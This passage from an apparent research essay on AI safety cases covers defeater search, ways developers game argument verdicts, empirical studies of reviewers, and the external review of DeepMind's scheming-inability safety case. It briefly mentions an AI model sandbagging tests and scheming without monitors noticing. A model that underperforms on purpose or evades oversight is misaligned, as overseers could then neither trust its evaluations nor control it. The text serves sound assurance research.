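The reply works because the missing hazard is now in the graph. But the third stage is risky because, in Hawkins's diagram, the updated log defeats the report before anyone has made the pump safer. Hawkins then adds the claim about allergies. If a team forgot that step, Dung's reinstatement would restore the safety claim as soon as somebody edited the log. A simple extra check could prevent this by comparing the log with the diagram and flagging any hazard that has no claim.

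A regulator could also make the search for hazards part of the argument. Greenwell and colleagues define arguing from ignorance as supporting a claim by citing a lack of evidence against it, unless the argument also cites a sufficiently thorough search for such evidence. Grounded semantics has the same flaw, because it accepts any argument that nothing attacks. To avoid this, a developer could add the premise "we have searched adequately for other hazards" to the main inference and classify it as an issue, so that it needs its own support. A program still couldn't find the missing hazard, but it could report that the safety case gave no evidence of a search.

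Software can find some missing evidence automatically if a list of required evidence already exists. *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations*, by Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez, describes software that compares a company's planned development process with the requirements of a European standard for space software. If the standard requires a designer to have certain skills and the plan doesn't record them, the software reports the gap and recommends a correction. It then generates the safety argument from the corrected plan. Because the method relies on the standard, it can't find evidence that the standard's writers forgot to require. It also shows only that the developer planned to produce the evidence, not that the evidence will be good.

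Reviewers can use the defeater taxonomy as a looser list, going through its categories for every important claim. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* warns that fixed categories may limit people's creativity, particularly with new kinds of defeater. This is a serious limitation for AI. The taxonomy's drone examples would help a reviewer notice unrepresentative tests, but they might not suggest that a model could underperform on purpose.

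Who does the searching matters at least as much. The hazard analysis behind Nimrod's safety case took years, but the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in it. For an AI model, the equivalent group might include the engineers who monitor it every day and the users who have seen it behave strangely.

If two people search for problems separately, their results can be used to estimate roughly how many problems both missed. In the whole-airspace study, one reviewer marked ten problems and the other marked eight, with four in common. The second reviewer therefore found 40% of the first one's problems. If the second reviewer's eight were also 40% of all the problems, there were 20 in total. The two reviewers found 14 between them, which leaves six undiscovered. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the reviewers work independently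 and that every problem is equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to hold, and the estimate will be too low if both reviewers notice the same obvious problems. Even so, it is more informative about undiscovered problems than a diagram in which every known objection has an answer.

### Gaming the verdict

If a release depends on a label, the developer has an incentive to change the label in the easiest way. *Defeater Cards* uses the term "defeater hacking" for leaving out, misclassifying or selectively including defeaters so that a safety case looks robust.

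The easiest way to make a safety case look stronger than it is is to leave out an objection, because this requires no argument. A developer who answers 50 minor objections and omits the serious one has a graph that looks thoroughly tested, and every label in it may be correct. Regulators can make this harder by letting outsiders add objections to the graph and forbidding the developer from deleting them. *Defeater Cards* also suggests third-party assessments and drawing objections automatically from system logs and past failures.

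Weak replies are harder to prevent. Suppose a reviewer objects that the 60 hacking tasks had a ten-minute limit, and the developer gives five replies, one of which is that most companies use the same limit. Greenwell and colleagues would call that reply an appeal to common practice. If the developer draws each reply as a one-way attack, any one of them is enough to defeat the objection and restore the safety claim. The developer may have spent only a few minutes writing the replies, but the reviewer has to find and defeat all five and could run out of time before doing so.

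Nuisance objections create the reverse problem, where a reviewer can stall a developer. Requiring each reply and each objection to have its own evidence would help with both problems. An assessor could also require the developer to give its best reply first and allow another only if that one fails.

Developers can also split one argument into several. They could divide the 60 hacking tasks into six groups of ten, each with its own argument that the model is incapable of a cyberattack. The safety claim then stands as long as one of the six does. If a reviewer attacks only the first argument, the other five survive, even though the ten-minute limit applies to them all. A structured system can limit this by requiring all six to use the same named rule, so that a single undercutting attack defeats them all, but someone has to notice that the six are the same argument.

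A developer can also split a risk to get it under a threshold. Suppose a regulator tolerates any hazard with a probability below 1 in 5,000. A hazard with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would fail, but the developer could describe it as ten separate hazards of 1 in 10,000 each, and all ten would pass. Limiting the total probability as well as the probability of each hazard guards against this. Assurance 2.0 does this informally when assessors consider the combined effect of minor doubts.

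The opposite trick is to combine many claims into one. Haddon-Cave cites Kelly's example of a GSN goal that says all identified hazards have been "acceptably mitigated" and refers to the hazard log. If a program checks only that the goal has a supporting document, it will treat the goal as supported even if 40% of the entries in the log are open. To catch this, a tool would have to read the status of each entry, or the developer would have to draw a separate claim for each hazard.

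This can happen without dishonesty, because a team that already believes the system is safe will find weak replies convincing and awkward objections irrelevant. An assessor should therefore review some of the objections that the developer has closed, starting with the most severe, and read the evidence for closing them. For Nimrod, this would have meant asking why H73 was judged tolerable.

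## Does computing acceptability help reviewers find gaps?

A direct test would give several groups of reviewers the same safety case, with the same flaws planted in it, and compare how many flaws each group found. It would need at least four groups, because a formal method changes a review in three ways at once:

| Group | What the reviewers get |
|---|---|
| 1 | The safety case in ordinary prose |
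| 2 | The same case as a diagram, with every premise and inference step written out |
| 3 | The diagram, with instructions to write down objections to each step |
| 4 | The same as group 3, with labels that a program recomputes after each objection |

Group 2's lead over group 1 would measure the benefit of writing the argument out, and group 3's lead over group 2 would measure the benefit of having to look for objections. Only the difference between groups 3 and 4 would measure the effect of computing acceptability. In a simpler trial comparing only groups 1 and 4, reviewers of the results would attribute the whole improvement to the software, even if the labels had contributed nothing.

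The organisers should count false alarms and hours spent as well as flaws found. They should plant some flaws that are visible in the graph and some that take outside knowledge to find, such as a missing hazard. Labels help directly only with the visible flaws. They might help reviewers find a missing hazard by drawing attention to important claims that nobody has attacked, or they might hinder the search by making those claims look settled.

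Such a trial seems feasible. Suppose the number of flaws found has a standard deviation of three between reviewers, and the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two flaws between two groups. It would need about 36 reviewers per group, or 144 across the four groups. If each reviewer spent one day, the trial would take less than twice as much work as the external review of DeepMind's safety case.

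None of the studies below is a trial of this kind. Their indirect evidence is strongest for looking for objections and weaker for writing the argument out. They also show that a program computing the verdict would avoid mistakes that people make, but not that correcting those mistakes reveals gaps.

### Working out which arguments stand

If reviewers already work out the right labels in their heads, a program can save them time but can't correct them. Several experiments have tested whether people judge arguments as the semantics predict.

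In 2010, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues used two small graphs, one showing simple reinstatement, in which C attacks B and B attacks A, and the other a floating case, like the two engineers who give incompatible explanations of an old log. *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019) reports that preferred semantics predicted people's judgments of the floating case better than grounded semantics did. So people tended to accept a conclusion that followed from each of two contradictory explanations. If safety reviewers do the same, grounded labels would make them more cautious.

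Cramer and Guillaume ran their own, larger study with 61 undergraduates. It used 12 graphs of three to eight arguments each, 60 in all, and each student judged six graphs. The students imagined looking for buried treasure on an island where some islanders lie. In one example, Greg says Hans is untrustworthy, Hans says Irina is untrustworthy, and Irina says there is treasure near the northern tip. This graph has the same shape as the hacking dispute before the reviewer raised D.

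The students saw both the text and a diagram of the attacks. They marked each argument "accept", "undecided" or "reject", discussed their answers in groups of about three, and then gave final answers individually. The table shows how often three of the semantics predicted those final answers.

| Semantics | All 61 students | 49 students with mostly coherent answers | 27 of those 49 who departed from grounded semantics |
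|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 75% | 83% | 73% |
| CF2 | 75% | 82% | 80% |
| Preferred | 68% | 75% | 74% |

Inside a cycle, CF2 accepts any conflict-free set that can't be enlarged without creating a conflict, even if the set can't defend itself. For the three test teams that fault each other's software in a ring, CF2 therefore gives three extensions, each accepting one team's argument, whereas grounded and preferred semantics accept none. If all three teams' arguments also attacked a fourth, CF2 would reject the fourth because every extension contains one of its attackers.

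The match with grounded semantics is less impressive than it looks because grounded semantics leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided. Someone who ticked "undecided" every time would have agreed with it 80% of the time, more often than the students did. The last column covers students who gave at least one coherent answer that differed from the grounded prediction, and selecting them this way lowers the grounded score.

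In contrast, an earlier study by the same researchers found that CF2 and three related semantics predicted people's judgments significantly better than grounded semantics did, according to *SCF2* (2019). Cramer and Guillaume suspect that the later study's harder graphs and fictional setting led more students to choose "undecided" whenever they saw a reason for doubt. They haven't tested this explanation, but it would be a problem for large safety cases, because a reviewer who cautiously marks everything undecided gives the developer no idea where to start.

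The most useful result for safety cases doesn't depend on which semantics is best. Cramer and Guillaume also checked whether each answer was coherent with the student's other answers, using three rules that all the semantics they tested obey. These match the rules for a complete labelling, except that students could also reject an argument if they were undecided about one of its attackers.

About 13% of the final answers broke at least one of these rules, even though the students had the diagram in front of them and had just discussed it. Twelve of the 61 students broke a rule in at least a fifth of their answers. At the average rate, someone labelling 400 arguments by hand would make about 53 such mistakes, whereas a program would make none.

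Experienced engineers might do better than undergraduates, and most threads in a safety review are probably simpler than these graphs, which the researchers chose to reveal differences between semantics. Still, this is evidence that people need help working out consequences. It isn't evidence about finding gaps, because the researchers had already drawn every attack.

### Writing the argument out

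In a real dispute, people may see different argument graphs. Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, recruited people online to judge two dialogues about flu vaccines. They collected 156 responses and kept the 80 that passed checks of language, attention and comprehension. These came from 69 people, 11 of whom judged both dialogues.

One dialogue starts with the statement that hospital staff don't need flu shots. A second speaker replies that staff are exposed to the virus a lot. The first speaker answers that a mask is enough, and later that the vaccine causes flu. The second speaker rebuts both points. If each reply attacks the statement it answers, the opening statement is labelled out.

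At each of five steps, the participants rated how much they agreed with every statement, on a seven-point scale, and gave their reasons. They also said whether one statement was a good reason for or against another. Polberg and Hunter call the study exploratory and its results indicative, but several of its findings matter for safety reviews:

- People interpreted the relations between statements differently, and not always as the researchers had intended.
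- Some could tell that two statements were connected but not how.
- They saw positive relations that Dung's notion of defence doesn't fully explain.
- They relied on personal knowledge that they didn't necessarily disclose.
- Learning a new and correct fact didn't always change their minds.

When two reviewers read a dispute differently, a program will compute correct labels for each reading, and the two sets of labels may differ. Writing down every attack and support lets the reviewers find their disagreement before they run the program.

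The finding about undisclosed knowledge suggests one way computed labels could reveal gaps. If the program labels a claim "in" and an experienced engineer still doesn't believe it, the engineer may be relying on an objection that nobody has recorded. An assessor who asks about the mismatch might bring out that objection. This seems to be the strongest argument for showing labels to reviewers, but it only works if reviewers feel free to disagree with the labels. None of these studies tested this idea.

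Writing out the contents of claims, and not just the links between them, makes more checks possible. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, propose translating each GSN node into predicate logic, which represents a sentence as a property of an object or a relation between objects. They took their vocabulary from the whole-airspace safety study, one of the three arguments that Greenwell and colleagues had searched for fallacies. An argument that a system is safe because its two parts are safe becomes, in slightly simplified form:

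```
isSafe(part1) AND isSafe(part2)  =>  isSafe(system)
```

A program can recognise this pattern and search for a premise that the parts don't interact dangerously. If the premise is missing, the program reports a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole has the properties of its parts. It can catch a faulty analogy in the same way. If the developer argues that a new system is safe because a similar one is, the program looks for a premise that the differences between them are minor.

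Yuan and colleagues describe methods of this kind for six fallacies, including appeals to the wrong authority, ambiguous language, circular argument, and confusion of necessary with sufficient conditions. Each check depends on somebody having anticipated the mistake. A developer can also easily satisfy a check without fixing anything, by adding "the differences are minor" whether or not they are. But that puts the assumption in the open, where a reviewer can attack it.

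Yuan and colleagues offer no evidence that their proposal works, and they acknowledge that they haven't adequately addressed evaluation. They suggest running the method on the safety cases that Greenwell and colleagues examined, to see whether it finds the same fallacies. That would be a useful start, though the test would also need to count false alarms. Since the vocabulary came from one of those cases, the other two would be the fairer test.

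Practical experience is more encouraging, but the evidence comes from interviews. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people with an average of 16 years' experience in assurance, recruited from the researchers' professional networks. Twelve said they prepare assurance cases partly to capture arguments in a structured way. One described safety documents that ran to hundreds of pages and were hard to navigate until an assurance case connected each piece of evidence to an argument. Four complained about structured notations, including one who thought most of the extra elements distracted from premises and reasoning. These accounts suggest that structure helps people navigate a case, but they don't show that it helps people find what is missing.

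### Having to look for objections

Reviewers can look for objections more systematically if they know which questions to ask. *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering* (Yuan and Kelly, 2011) describes ten common forms of safety argument, called schemes. Each has a template for the premises and conclusion, and a list of critical questions that point to its likely weaknesses.

They apply one scheme, argument from historical data, to the Nimrod. Service records put past fuel leaks in a range that counted as "Improbable", so the safety case treated future leaks as improbable too. Yuan and Kelly match the scheme's critical questions with criticisms from Haddon-Cave's inquiry, including these:

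| Critical question | Problem with the Nimrod argument |
|---|---|
| How credible is the source? | The incident database might not include every minor leak |
| Do other sources agree? | Maintenance staff thought that leaks from fuel couplings were far more frequent |
| Have changes made past experience invalid? | Engineers had modified the aircraft for in-flight refuelling |

Yuan and Kelly suggest that asking these questions might have prevented the accident. The questions fit the case well, but Yuan and Kelly wrote them after reading the inquiry's criticisms. Giving the questions to reviewers who don't know what went wrong would be a stronger test.

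Under the scheme for validation testing, reviewers ask whether the tests reflect real use, whether there are enough of them, and whether the testers performed them properly. For the 60 hacking tasks, a reviewer would ask whether the tasks represent a real attack, whether 60 failures are enough, and whether all the test machines started. But neither of the two schemes about testing includes a question about whether the system might have failed on purpose. Nobody had to ask that about an insulin pump, one of Yuan and Kelly's main examples. Someone reviewing an AI system who relied on the original list could answer every question and still miss sandbagging.

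Critical questions also combine well with formal argumentation. A tool could recognise an argument's scheme and add the answer to each critical question as an issue premise. It would then compute acceptability and report any answer that lacked support, although the list of questions, not the computation, would have revealed the gap.

Yuan and Kelly also propose organising reviews as dialogue games, in which rules determine what each side may say next. They left testing to future work, but Yuan and colleagues later described DiaSAR, a tool that follows this approach. The developer draws a GSN argument and passes the turn to a reviewer, who can accept, question or challenge any element or propose a counter-argument. The developer must respond before passing the turn back. The review ends when the reviewer accepts or rejects the argument or the developer withdraws it.

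DiaSAR mainly contributes a way to stop the developer from ignoring an objection. It doesn't compute which side has won. When the developer responds to an objection, the tool removes the objection's symbol from the screen. This is risky because a later reviewer who looked only at the diagram would see neither the objection nor how good the answer was.

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, 12 of whom had used defeaters. One said that their organisation had already written safety cases for each release of its product when it first tried defeaters, and that it then found about 25 problems it had never noticed, about 12 of which were hard to fix.

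This is better evidence than a success on a new product would be, because the organisation had already reviewed the same product in other ways. But, as with BlackBerry QNX's similar report, the method's novelty may explain part of the success, and people are more likely to remember a dramatic success than a wasted month. The success also came from searching for doubts, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone computed which arguments were acceptable.

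Practitioners also said they don't know when to stop looking for defeaters. Computed labels wouldn't help with this, since a graph looks the same whether the search for objections was thorough or short. Practitioners added that a claim can often be reworded as a defeater, which lets a case accumulate "resolved" doubts that were never really doubts. Thirteen of the 19 named extra work as a barrier to methods for assessing confidence.

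An independent check of the objections helps reviewers find gaps. Engineers who built an eliminative argument for the Large Hadron Collider's machine protection system asked experts at CERN, which runs the collider, about the defeaters they had found. The experts confirmed all of them and added only a handful, which suggests that the engineers had raised few false alarms and missed few defeaters. But experts may find it easier to agree with a list than to think of what it lacks, and this check wouldn't reveal a problem that both groups overlooked.

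Language models could make searching for objections much less work. They can already draft reviews of assurance cases, although people still need to refine the results. Suppose a safety case has 20 real flaws, and a model raises 200 objections, 15 of which each identify a different flaw. If people need ten minutes to judge each objection, they will spend about 33 hours, mostly on false alarms, and will still miss five flaws. That effort may be worthwhile for a dangerous system.

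People should decide which of these objections, and which replies to them, enter the graph, and should record the ones they exclude. If the objections went straight into a solver, 185 unanswered false alarms could cause most of the case's claims to be labelled "out". If another model wrote the replies, it could restore the claims just as quickly, but the labels would then depend on an exchange that no person had checked.

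### A first reading and a structured review compared

The external review of DeepMind's safety case is a rare opportunity to compare what the same people found before and after using a structured method. At the end of the project, the team revisited the doubts its members had listed on their first reading.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* credits the structured method with revealing important concerns. But its appendix on the first reading reports that the team's combined initial doubts already included many of the points it later developed. It was also clear from the start that the safety case was incomplete. How much each reviewer spotted depended on their experience with AI, AI evaluations and safety assurance.

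The structured review also left some things out. The team found four significant points on the original list that it hadn't developed further:

- The safety case is about whether the model can scheme, not whether it tends to.
- It treats the ability to scheme as all or nothing, although a model could have part of it.
- A model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
- The case presents itself as an argument from inability, but its discussion of human oversight suggests an argument that people can control the model.

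The reviewers say they might have developed these with more time. A formal graph could have kept track of the first three as unanswered objections, but so could a checklist. The fourth is a complaint about the kind of argument DeepMind was making, which is hard to represent as an attack on any particular claim.

The later weeks clearly added detail. The team tied each of its 20 defeaters to a particular claim, found real accidents to use as counterexamples, and checked whether the papers DeepMind cited supported its claims. A developer can act on findings like these much more easily than on a general impression that the case is incomplete.

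Even so, the comparison can't show that the structure caused the improvement. The structured review lasted about six weeks, so the reviewers had far more time than in their first reading, and they could also discuss the case and search the literature. Six weeks of unstructured reading might have produced much of the same detail. On the other hand, the comparison probably understates the structured method's usefulness, because the team had studied CAE and Assurance 2.0 the week before the first reading and already knew what a good safety case should contain. The appendix doesn't show how many of the 20 defeaters were on the original list, so readers can't quantify the difference.

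A control group would have made this much clearer. A second team with similar experience could have spent the same number of hours on the safety case without learning the method, and independent judges could have rated both teams' findings without knowing which team wrote them. Even that experiment would test only the written structure and the search for objections, because the reviewers never used a program to compute which of DeepMind's claims survived the objections.

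The first reading may have been enough to decide on the safety case. The reviewers say that if they had been working closely with DeepMind, they could have quickly rejected it on grounds they found very early, and asked for the missing information before spending more time. A regulator with few staff could reasonably begin the same way, by having several experienced people read the case independently, and save the detailed graph for cases that pass this first reading.
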